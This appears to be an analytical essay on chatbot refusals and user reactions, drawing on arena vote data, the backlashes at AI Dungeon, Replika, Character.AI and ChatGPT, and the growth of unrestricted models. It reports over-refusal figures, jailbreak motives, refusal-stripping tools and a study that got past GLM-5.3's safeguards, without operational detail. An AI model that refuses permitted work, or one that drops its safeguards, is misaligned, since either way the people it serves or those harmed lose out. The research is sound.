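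A strong model that wins 70% of decided votes against a weaker rival when both answer has a utility lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If it refuses an unflagged prompt that the rival answers, the difference becomes 0.85 − 2.06 = −1.21, and its chance of winning falls from 70% to 23%. On a flagged prompt, it falls to about 37%. To break even when refusing an unflagged prompt, a model would have to win 89% of decided votes when both answer. Refusing probably reduces the chance of winning by more than these figures show, because Pasch's rates include contests in which both models refused.

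### Strict and permissive providers

Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models give better replies and hold larger market shares than open-source ones, even though they refuse more often. Someone with a risky prompt may prefer a weaker model that answers over a stronger one that refuses, so strict moderation by the leading companies helps open-source models compete and makes the market less concentrated. If every provider had to follow the same moderation policy, the weaker models would lose that advantage, and Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary companies.

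This gives each provider a reason to relax its policy. A company that refuses a request loses users, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers and will never know about it. A common rule would remove the incentive to be slightly laxer than competitors, but a regulator who imposed one might entrench the biggest firms. A strict company acting alone prevents less harm than its refusals suggest, since some of the people it turns away will get an answer elsewhere. How much less depends on the request, because a weaker model can write an insult about as well as a strong one but may fail at a difficult synthesis.

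The pressure on providers to refuse less is easy to exaggerate. Caoui considers two ways people might use these services: picking the best model for each prompt, or using one company for everything. In the first case, a strict provider loses only the prompts it refuses, which are a small share of the total. In the second, the user weighs an occasional refusal against everything else the model does well. A provider with a clear lead in quality can refuse quite a lot of ordinary users' odd requests without losing those users, but it can't count on keeping a toxicologist, whose work may consist mostly of prompts it refuses.

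### Votes as training data

The incentive becomes more direct when developers train on the votes. Much like a choice model, a reward model learns from pairs of replies by scoring each one and adjusting the scores until the preferred reply usually scores higher. If refusals lose six times as often as they win, the reward model learns to score them low, and a chatbot trained to earn high scores learns to refuse less. The votes don't limit this change to mistaken refusals, so the chatbot may also learn to answer requests it should refuse.

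LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. In April 2025 the site complained that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 without making it clear enough that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The complaint was about disclosure, not refusals, but a company that will tune a model to win votes has a motive to train refusals out of it.

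The main objection to training on votes is that they record what the asker wanted and leave out the interests of anyone the answer could harm. Someone who asks for help poisoning a relative will vote for the model that helps. *EvalTree* (2025) found a milder version of this problem on Arena. In a group of prompts that included many toxic requests, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, because voters tended to prefer a toxic reply to a refusal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes a worse signal. Some users praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks, so a developer who treated the praise as approval would be rewarding the jailbreak.

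The votes can still be useful to developers. In Pasch's data, the moderation tool had not flagged 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. These unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Answers to prompts like these affect almost nobody but the asker, so when a refusal loses the vote, that is good evidence of over-refusal. The votes are poor evidence about dual-use biology, where answering a harmless-looking question can put other people at risk. Even toxicity is an imprecise guide to harm, because an obscene story that one adult reads in private may hurt nobody.

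One way to use this distinction is to penalise refusals only on harmless prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training a model with a reward that, on harmless prompts, averages a score for helpfulness and a score for not refusing. The second score comes from GPT-5-mini, which grades refusals on a five-point scale with scolding the user at the worst end. Someone still has to decide beforehand which prompts are harmless, because that can't be determined from the votes.

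### What a lost vote costs the provider

Caoui describes Arena's voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters, and notes that they ask more about mathematics and programming than ChatGPT's users do. Some are there to test the models, and may vote against a refusal to a question they asked only to see what would happen.

Arena voters also have less at stake in the features that users of ordinary services resent. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's original paper, describes a moderation tool that flags unsafe content, and the site has published large sets of conversations in full. But voters choose between two anonymous replies, and the same policies on storage, bans and police referral apply to both, so their votes don't measure how much those policies put people off.

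Users can also vote against a model without canceling a subscription, moving their chat history or giving up a chatbot that works inside their email. Caoui could not track users across sessions in the 2025 data, so we don't know whether people who voted against a refusal later avoided the model that refused.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring departures by comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this randomness as a natural experiment on logs from two research platforms. Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other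 six showed no clear effect.

Simple comparisons would have greatly overstated the effect of refusals. Users of Koala-13b, a small model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev compared similar prompts, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. The effect also depended on who was asking. A refusal from GPT-4o reduced the likelihood of continuing by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky prompts.

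Users who stay in a conversation after a refusal are not necessarily content. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, refused users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue, and 78% of the messages they then typed repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev warns against tuning a model for engagement alone, and against applying the figures to consumer products, since both platforms attracted enthusiasts and testers. Kireyev measured only whether people continued the same conversation, so the figures don't show whether users who left after a refusal later opened a new chat with the same model or never came back.

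## What users did when services tightened their rules

Longer records of user behavior exist for four services that restricted what people could do: AI Dungeon, Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT. The users who complained about the changes were not a random sample.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story a player types. In 2021 its best version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. That April, OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children and told the developer, Latitude, to act. Latitude switched on a filter and said staff might read private stories the filter flagged.

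Players learned about the filter by triggering it. Latitude later said the filter was a test and admitted that it had not warned players. The filter was also crude. WIRED reported complaints that even mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off.

The protests were mostly about privacy, not in defence of stories about children. Players believed that Latitude would read their private fiction about adults, a popular use of the game. They had reason to worry, since a security researcher had just shown that a flaw let outsiders read private stories.

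Some players cancelled their subscriptions, and some moved to NovelAI, a rival that opened in June 2021 with encrypted stories and no filter on text. One of its early models had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so people who moved probably accepted weaker writing to get privacy and freedom. Kireyev and Vitorino's model of the market would predict that choice, but no public count shows how many players moved.

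In August 2021 Latitude ended staff review of unpublished single-player stories and stopped suspending players over them. It still tried to stop the model from writing sexual content about children. This suggests that Latitude thought the surveillance had angered players more than the content restriction had. It is hard to tell whether the change won any players back, because Latitude was also moving away from OpenAI's models at the time.

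### Replika

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion. Its maker, Luka, had advertised erotic role-play and sold it to subscribers. In February 2023 the companions began to deflect sexual advances. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

Luka added the filters without warning, and users spent days guessing before its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, confirmed that the filters would stay. Many came to believe that the companion they knew was gone. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a case study in which users equated the change with their companion's death.

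De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, studied why Luka's ban on one activity had such a wide effect. After the update, users felt that their companion was no longer the same. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the "new" companion compared with the old one. Experiments showed the same pattern. In further studies, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. On this account, users might have accepted a companion that refused sex if it had still seemed to be the same person.

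Replika users demanded refunds and left poor reviews, and moderators of a Reddit forum for the app posted suicide-prevention resources. That March, Reuters reported that the app had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. Without a comparable figure from January, it is unclear how many users left.

In late March Luka offered the old version back to users who had joined before 1 February, but not to newer ones. Reactance theory predicts that the newer users would resent the filter less, because they had never had the freedom it removed. Comparing the two groups would have been a good test, but nobody seems to have done it.

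### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created. The company has blocked pornographic content since the service's early months, and for almost as long users have petitioned against the filter and shared ways around it. They wanted something the service did not allow. The rule was public, and most of today's users joined after it took effect, so secrecy and the loss of an earlier freedom explain little of their anger.

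In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, which then announced new protections for minors. It also removed a group of characters and users' past conversations with them. Users complained on Reddit that the company was making the whole service suitable for children and worse for adults.

A year later the company went further and announced that, from 25 November 2025, users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with characters. It gave teenagers almost four weeks' notice, reduced their daily chat time in stages, explained its reasons and apologised. Some adults objected to the age checks that came with the ban.

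Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier safety changes, and that he expected to lose more. His statement is the clearest admission in the four histories that users left, but he gave no count, and some of the missing teenagers may have claimed to be adults. The company offered the remaining teenagers other features, such as interactive stories, in place of chat.

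### ChatGPT loses GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. The change was mainly a product upgrade, although OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. It is a useful comparison because users lost something they valued even though no new rule prohibited what they were doing.

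OpenAI told users they were getting its most advanced model. A router would choose a faster or slower version of GPT-5 for each request, replacing a menu of models that chief executive Sam Altman called a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users felt they had lost control and some suspected deliberate deception.

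Users complained about quite different losses. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some had built their work around the old models and thought the router was now giving them cheaper ones. Others were grieving, and a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes described how GPT-4o had helped the poster through anxiety and depression.

Lai analysed 1,482 posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts with words about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. The share using the language of rights was 52% among posts with the strongest of these words, such as "forced".

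Lai sees a pattern consistent with reactance. The evidence is thin because only 31 posts used the strongest words, and the 52% refers to 16 of them. The two measures also overlap in meaning. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on users is already close to complaining about rights, so the two measures may reflect a single belief rather than a cause and its effect.

Few of these users wrote about moving to another service. Lai attributes this to their belief that the companion existed only inside ChatGPT. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one user wrote of a companion. An AI Dungeon player could start a new story on NovelAI, but a user who believed this could not move a companion to another service and could only try to change OpenAI's mind.

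The backlash worked for a time. Within days, Altman called the sudden removal of GPT-4o a mistake, brought it back for paying users and promised to show which model was answering. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who felt that the world was "semi-acceptable again" after finding the older models in the settings.

### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced safety routing before users discovered it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through a problem. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI did not say how users would know about the switch.

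Users noticed the switching in late September. One of them, lex-au, tested it and published the results in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025). Prompts meant for GPT-5 were going to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The Decoder reported that the tests suggested harmless personal remarks and questions about the model's persona could trigger the switch. One person's prompts can show that such switches happened, but not how often they happened to other people.

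Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", a far broader category than acute distress. He said that each switch between models was temporary and applied to a single message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

That last assurance was unreliable by OpenAI's own account. In October, a user quoted OpenAI's help page in Diana's (2025) forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*. On that page, OpenAI warned that a model's statements about its own identity could be mistaken and told users to rely on a "Used GPT-5" label under the reply. Another user complained that the label appeared on desktop only when users hovered over a small icon, and that the mobile app gave no sign of the switch.

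Some users felt patronised. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". Paying users were especially annoyed that they could not turn the routing off. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. One, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, was "fully capable of accepting GPT‑5" but wanted to know which model was answering.

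Still others decided that safety was an excuse for saving money. OpenAI's original plan doesn't fit that theory well, because reasoning models cost more to run than quick ones. But *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), from OpenAI, describes how the company changed where it sent many of these messages in October, and users couldn't check its motives. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber reported being stuck on a heavily limited model whatever the subject. Support staff called it a safety routing test, while the subscriber suspected a bug. Once people knew that a service could switch models without telling them, they could blame a switch for any disappointing answer.

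Users were still angry in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical, according to The Decoder. Users said the router had reacted to venting about work and to violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent users who wanted to speak freely. OpenAI replied that it had "a lot of feedback to work on".

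Nearly all the evidence about wrongly routed messages comes from posts like these. People whose distress the router correctly recognised had little reason to post about it, and might not have wanted to. The forums therefore can't show whether most of the router's decisions were good or bad.

### What became of the routing

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, apparently because of falling use and high costs rather than the protests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on WIRED, reported that slow answers from reasoning models had reduced the number of daily users. The router had also increased costs by raising the use of those models among free users from under 1% to 7%.

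When OpenAI removed the router, it also stopped forwarding distressed messages. It justified this by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, many of whom had probably never noticed the router. Oddly, subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept it, even though paying customers had complained about it.

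OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered warmth and more control over tone. It also promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less preaching. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of the model.

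OpenAI has since been more careful about replacing models. When it changed the default model again in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

It is less clear how ChatGPT now handles emotional messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains how to turn off automatic switching between a quick model and a slower one, but does not mention switching for safety. The October 2026 entries in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which introduce GPT-6, do not mention it either. OpenAI may have stopped switching models for these messages, or it may still do so but no longer write about it.

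Users still have reason to check the model label. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), some users reported in August 2026 that a small, weak model was answering them while the label named the stronger one they had picked. A reply in the thread promised an investigation. The thread doesn't indicate that safety was the cause, but a wrong label undermines users' main evidence of which model they are getting.

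### Adults under teenage limits

By the end of January 2026, OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age stated on the account, how long the account has existed and when the person is usually active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage limits, which include restrictions on graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play. An adult restricted by mistake can regain full access by proving their age, for example by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

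OpenAI presented age prediction as a way to give adults more freedom, since the company could relax the rules for them once it had identified the teenagers. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* reported in 2025 that verified adults would be able to write erotica. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was still working towards a version for adults, although it had already introduced the limits for suspected teenagers.

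ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even an accurate system will misjudge the age of many adults. If nearly all of those users were adults and the software misjudged 1% of them, about 7 million adults would be under teenage limits. The 1% is only an illustration. Adults who say this happened to them have mostly said so in forums, and the real rate can't be estimated from those posts.

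An adult mistaken for a teenager may well resent it more than an ordinary refusal, because age prediction is a judgement about that particular user, based on habits they may not know OpenAI examines. Correcting the mistake also requires more personal information. Someone who came to ChatGPT to discuss something private may prefer the teenage limits to sending a selfie, and OpenAI would then be unable to tell that adult from a teenager.

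### Cybersecurity and verified access

Security researchers have a similar problem, because their honest work looks like an attack. They search for weaknesses in software and write code to prove they are real. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began redirecting risky-looking requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. It also opened a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that let researchers keep using the stronger model if they verified their identity.

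Some programmers complained on developer forums that they had received the weaker model while doing ordinary work. As with emotional routing, these complaints show that users suspected mistakes, but not how common the mistakes were. OpenAI has since made the process more visible, for instance by showing notices to users of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI says that if it temporarily restricts an account over suspected misuse, ChatGPT will notify the user, who can contest the restriction.

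Verified access gives professionals a way to show that the suspicion is wrong, which the emotional router never did. OpenAI now uses verified access outside cybersecurity too. Its release notes describe a plan that gives academic laboratories free ChatGPT accounts for life-science research, but the laboratories need separate approval to use GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model.

That plan shows how verification favors large institutions. Applications are open to laboratories at American universities and must come from the head of the laboratory, which is easy for a large institution to arrange. An independent security researcher, a student or a toxicologist at a small hospital may be just as honest but have far fewer credentials. Verification also works badly for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher investigating a government's spyware.

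### Restriction, secrecy or loss

Wu provides the fullest evidence on what the ChatGPT protesters wanted, having collected 61,846 #keep4o posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. About 27,600 of them made a specific demand. The table shows the share of those posts that made each main demand; a post could make several.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability, such as explaining changes and answering users | 46% |
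| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control over the choice of model | 20% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

People disliked the switch mostly because they thought the other model was worse. Among posts that opposed routing and similar changes, 39% argued that the alternatives were no match for GPT-4o, 30% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and only 15% appealed to users' rights. Demands for accountability were slightly more common than demands for the model itself, but this doesn't show that secrecy was the main grievance, because accountability covers much more than disclosure, including calls for OpenAI to admit the effects of its decisions.

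The timing also suggests that users were reacting more to loss than to secrecy. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had publicly announced two weeks earlier, rather than when users discovered the hidden routing. The comparison is imperfect because by February the movement had been organising for six months and had a fixed date to organise around. Still, if secrecy had been the main cause, the advance notice should have calmed people more than it did.

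Wu's percentages call for some caution because a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and so far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200. The coders agreed reasonably well on the main categories, but small differences in the table are weak evidence.

Loss also explains the Replika protest better than secrecy does. The protest continued after Kuyda confirmed that the filters would stay, and Luka eventually gave users back the old companion. At AI Dungeon, by contrast, many players objected most to strangers reading their stories. At Character.AI, the restriction alone kept a campaign going for years. Advance notice would probably have prevented some of the suspicion in these cases, but it could not have replaced what users had lost.

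### How many users left

There is little public data on how many users left, and none of it isolates the effect of a safety feature. BGR, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI told investors time spent in ChatGPT fell slightly after the company began restricting content in August 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o the same month, so the restrictions, the new model or something else could have caused the decline.

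Subscription figures do not suggest a mass departure. About 35 million people paid for ChatGPT in July 2025, roughly 5% of its weekly users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025). OpenAI forecast 122 million consumer subscribers for 2026, Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, but that forecast relied on a much cheaper plan with advertising. A service can also lose many of its most devoted users and still grow if it attracts enough new ones.

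The protesters were few. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 110,000 weekly ChatGPT users, which averaged almost ten posts each. The Reddit users who questioned OpenAI were also unusual. The Decoder pointed out that the forum attracts technically skilled enthusiasts, while most ChatGPT users never look at the choice of models.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% may understate how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it, because by then only paying users had that option. If the figure was a share of all users, and about 5% of users still paid, then around 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. That is still a small minority, but 0.1% of 700 million people would be 700,000, far more than ever posted under the hashtag.

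Forums can also understate discontent. Someone who had already cancelled and moved to another service had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, a campaign to keep a model. So the small share of posts mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, 2.3% of those Wu could classify, is weak evidence that few users planned to leave.

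## Why people jailbreak models or move to unrestricted ones

Users who dislike a service's limits can try to jailbreak the model, or keep their account and take whatever it refuses to an unrestricted model. Most people who have explained their jailbreaking to researchers said they were curious, having fun or looking for a particular answer. Few mentioned a grievance about safety features, although researchers have rarely asked about one.

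### What jailbreakers say they want

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Most (more than 14) did it for fun. Many (7 to 13) were also worried about the harm these models could do and wanted to expose their weaknesses. Many mentioned the credit they got on social media, and some (4 to 6) did it for a living.

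Interviewees had made a game of getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. They treated refusals as puzzles to solve. Reactance doesn't explain this well, because nobody had lost the freedom to ask a chatbot such questions. One interviewee did object to OpenAI's attitude, but thought the company had too little control over its models.

The sample leaves out some important people. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. Someone planning a crime would be unlikely to volunteer, and someone who had quietly got round one annoying refusal at work would be hard to find. Resentment may also have come up more often than the findings suggest, because the researchers labelled some interview passages "censorship" or "unwanted safety" but left both labels uncategorised instead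 of placing them with the motives.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed more ordinary users: 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. About 58% said a chatbot had never refused them a task. The researchers asked 338 of the others whether they had ever tried to get an answer that a chatbot had deliberately withheld, and 231 had, which is 68% of those asked and about a quarter of the whole sample.

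The main reasons those 231 people gave were exploring what the chatbot could do (129), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). More than 100 gave more than one reason. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried. None of the factors the researchers measured, including concern about privacy and security, reliably predicted who would try.

These figures can't show how many people acted out of resentment, because Grosse and Ebert offered only those three reasons and a space to write in others. Of the two people who used the space, one was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misunderstood and "I was doing nothing wrong". The second answer comes closest to the belief that the model was working against its user. The question was also so broad that a person who politely rephrased a question once would count along with someone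 who spent a weekend trying to defeat a safety classifier.

### Would they have done it anyway?

A refusal is always part of why people jailbreak a model or move to an unrestricted one, because without one they would have nothing to get around. It is less clear whether users' beliefs about the refusal matter. A toxicologist who needs a figure for work will look for it elsewhere even if she thinks the provider meant well. Many of the refused users in Kireyev's logs repeated their request, but that shows only that they still wanted the answer.

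People with harmful plans don't need a grievance against restricted models to turn to unrestricted ones. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes the growing malicious use of unrestricted models, which can produce malware and scams. A fraudster who wants a convincing scam email will use whichever model writes one, however kindly another model refuses.

Some people bypass or remove a model's refusals on principle. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that strips refusals out of open models, calls safety training "censorship". Someone with that view objects to the practice itself, so a provider can't win them over by refusing less often or more politely. Other principled jailbreakers don't object to their own chatbot. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who jailbreak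 suspected bots on social media to show that no human is writing the posts.

A provider could probably most easily change the behaviour of users who feel accused after making harmless requests. We won't know how much jailbreaking comes from feeling mistreated until a provider randomly varies its refusals and counts how many users try to get round them.

### Counting unrestricted models

Most unrestricted models begin as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such files, and tested 20 of them. On average, these 20 complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for five unaltered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) is a newer count that includes applications built on altered models. *Silent Brothers*, by security researchers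 at SentinelLABS, looked for publicly reachable machines running open models.

| Source | Count | Why it doesn't measure users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 43.1 million downloads, up to September 2025 | One person can download a model many times |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 repositories (pages hosting files), January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 hold repackaged copies, and only 3,471 hold original altered models |
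| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 models tagged as unrestricted, July 2026 | A tag doesn't show that anyone uses the model |
| 10a Labs | 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub | Some may have no users except their author |
| SentinelLABS | 175,000 machines | The scan covered open models in general, not only altered ones |

The 43.1 million downloads are weak evidence of a mass movement, since a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Sokhansanj also searched for terms such as "roleplay", so the total may include models that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

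A download is a request for a file, and Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made the requests. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since someone who runs a model on a rented server may fetch the files again each time the server starts, and others download a model to study it, or try it once and delete it. The counts can also be too low, because one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people through an app, and Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 of the 8,608 repositories. Even an exact count of users wouldn't show whether they had ever used ChatGPT or Claude, or had stopped using them.

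Many people who run models on their own computers keep using online services. *'AI is from the devil.'* (Zufferey, Gaballah et al., 2025) surveyed 422 people, including some who used only local models, both kinds, or no chatbot at all. Those who used both kinds used online services more often and for more purposes than other online users did, and shared more personal data with those services. They may just be enthusiasts who use every kind of AI heavily. Half of the online users said they were willing to stop for privacy reasons, such as a data leak, but people who say this in a survey may not actually stop.

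The growth of unrestricted models doesn't show why people want them. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. 10a Labs links the acceleration, which began in mid-2025, to software that made the models easier to install. Some of the growth could also reflect user frustration, since OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's rules during part of the same period. The increase in altered models has a clearer explanation, as new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338 after a simple tool for making them appeared in November 2025.

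The applications people build give some idea of what they want. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy by hand, so the 25% is a rough estimate. The share of users who mean harm may also be different, because the figure counts applications.

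### Services that sell fewer refusals

People who want an unrestricted model no longer have to run it on their own computers. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones, and commissioned an altered model that reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, notes that some services advertise low refusal rates and promise to keep no logs. The promise about logs appeals to users who object to being watched, which is a separate complaint from being refused.

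Abliteration, a start-up in California, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reported that the start-up's latest model is a version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards. The search keywords on the start-up's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, include "claude refused prompt alternative". *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026) reported that the company is trying to attract developers who find the safeguards on models such as Claude Fable 5 excessive. The model still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

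The marketing shows that sellers see users who have been refused as potential customers, but not how many of them buy or whether buyers cancel existing subscriptions.

### When strict rules could increase harm

Some critics worry that strict safety features displace harm instead of preventing it. Suppose a provider tightens its rules, and some of the people it refuses move to an unrestricted model. That model doesn't refuse their later requests either, nobody reviews their conversations, and someone who becomes suicidal may not be shown a crisis line. If enough people move and do enough additional harm afterward, the stricter rules increase total harm.

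Assume for simplicity that everyone with a harmful plan whom the rule blocks either moves or gives up. Displacement then outweighs deterrence when

*s* × *r* > 1

- *s* is the movers' share of the harm that all the blocked people would have done on the original service without the new rule.
- *r* is the harm the movers do on the unrestricted model, divided by the harm they would have done on the original service.

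In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people would use a chatbot to do 1,000 units of harm if there were no rule against it. The rule blocks them all, and the 100 most determined move to an unrestricted model. Those 100 would have done 400 of the 1,000 units, so *s*, their share of the original harm, is 0.4. The rule still reduces total harm if they do twice as much after moving (800 units), but it backfires if they do three times as much (1,200 units). If the movers were no more dangerous than the others, *s* would be 0.1, and the rule would backfire only if they did more than ten times as much harm after moving.

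Since *s* can't be more than 1, *r* must be more than 1, so for these people the unrestricted model must be more dangerous than the original service was before the new rule. A model that is only as dangerous would reduce the rule's benefit without reversing it.

Harmless users can change the result. Suppose the rule also wrongly refuses 50,000 of them, and 1,000 move to the new service. Losing protections such as crisis responses there adds an average of 0.3 units of harm per person, or 300 in total. In the case where the determined movers did 800 units, the total is 1,100 and the rule backfires. If half as many harmless users were wrongly refused and half as many moved, the total would be 950 and the rule would still help. These numbers are invented too, but they show why reducing over-refusal could matter even to someone who cares only about preventing harm.

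### Who moves, and to what

Defenders of strict rules reply that most users stay, which fits the histories of ChatGPT and other services. But a company could keep 99% of its customers and still lose nearly all of those with serious criminal plans, who are the group that matters here. Nobody has measured *s*, and the people who would raise it most have good reason to avoid surveys.

A second reply is that inconvenience deters casual misuse. Someone who wants to harass a former partner on a bad evening may give up after a refusal, while an organised fraudster will keep looking. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone a model with them already removed. If 10a Labs is right that new applications followed ease of installation, inconvenience does deter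 people. But that inconvenience is shrinking, because hosted services require no installation.

Defenders also point out that unrestricted models tend to be weaker, which is still true of many that people run at home. Of the repositories 10a Labs found, 41% hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary laptop or graphics card. But the best open models are now only months behind closed ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that this open model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

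Its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison. Even so, if Claude refuses to help a criminal, they now have a much better alternative than they had a year ago.

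A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, concludes that governments should worry less about guardrails on leading models and more about securing computer systems. This is a weaker claim than displacement because it implies that guardrails prevent less harm than before, but not that they add to it.

The inequality also leaves out time. A restriction that criminals eventually get around can still prevent harm if defenders use the delay to find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own. According to Fasano and colleagues, those teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the roughly five months before a comparable open model arrived.

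## Monitoring, account bans and reports to the police

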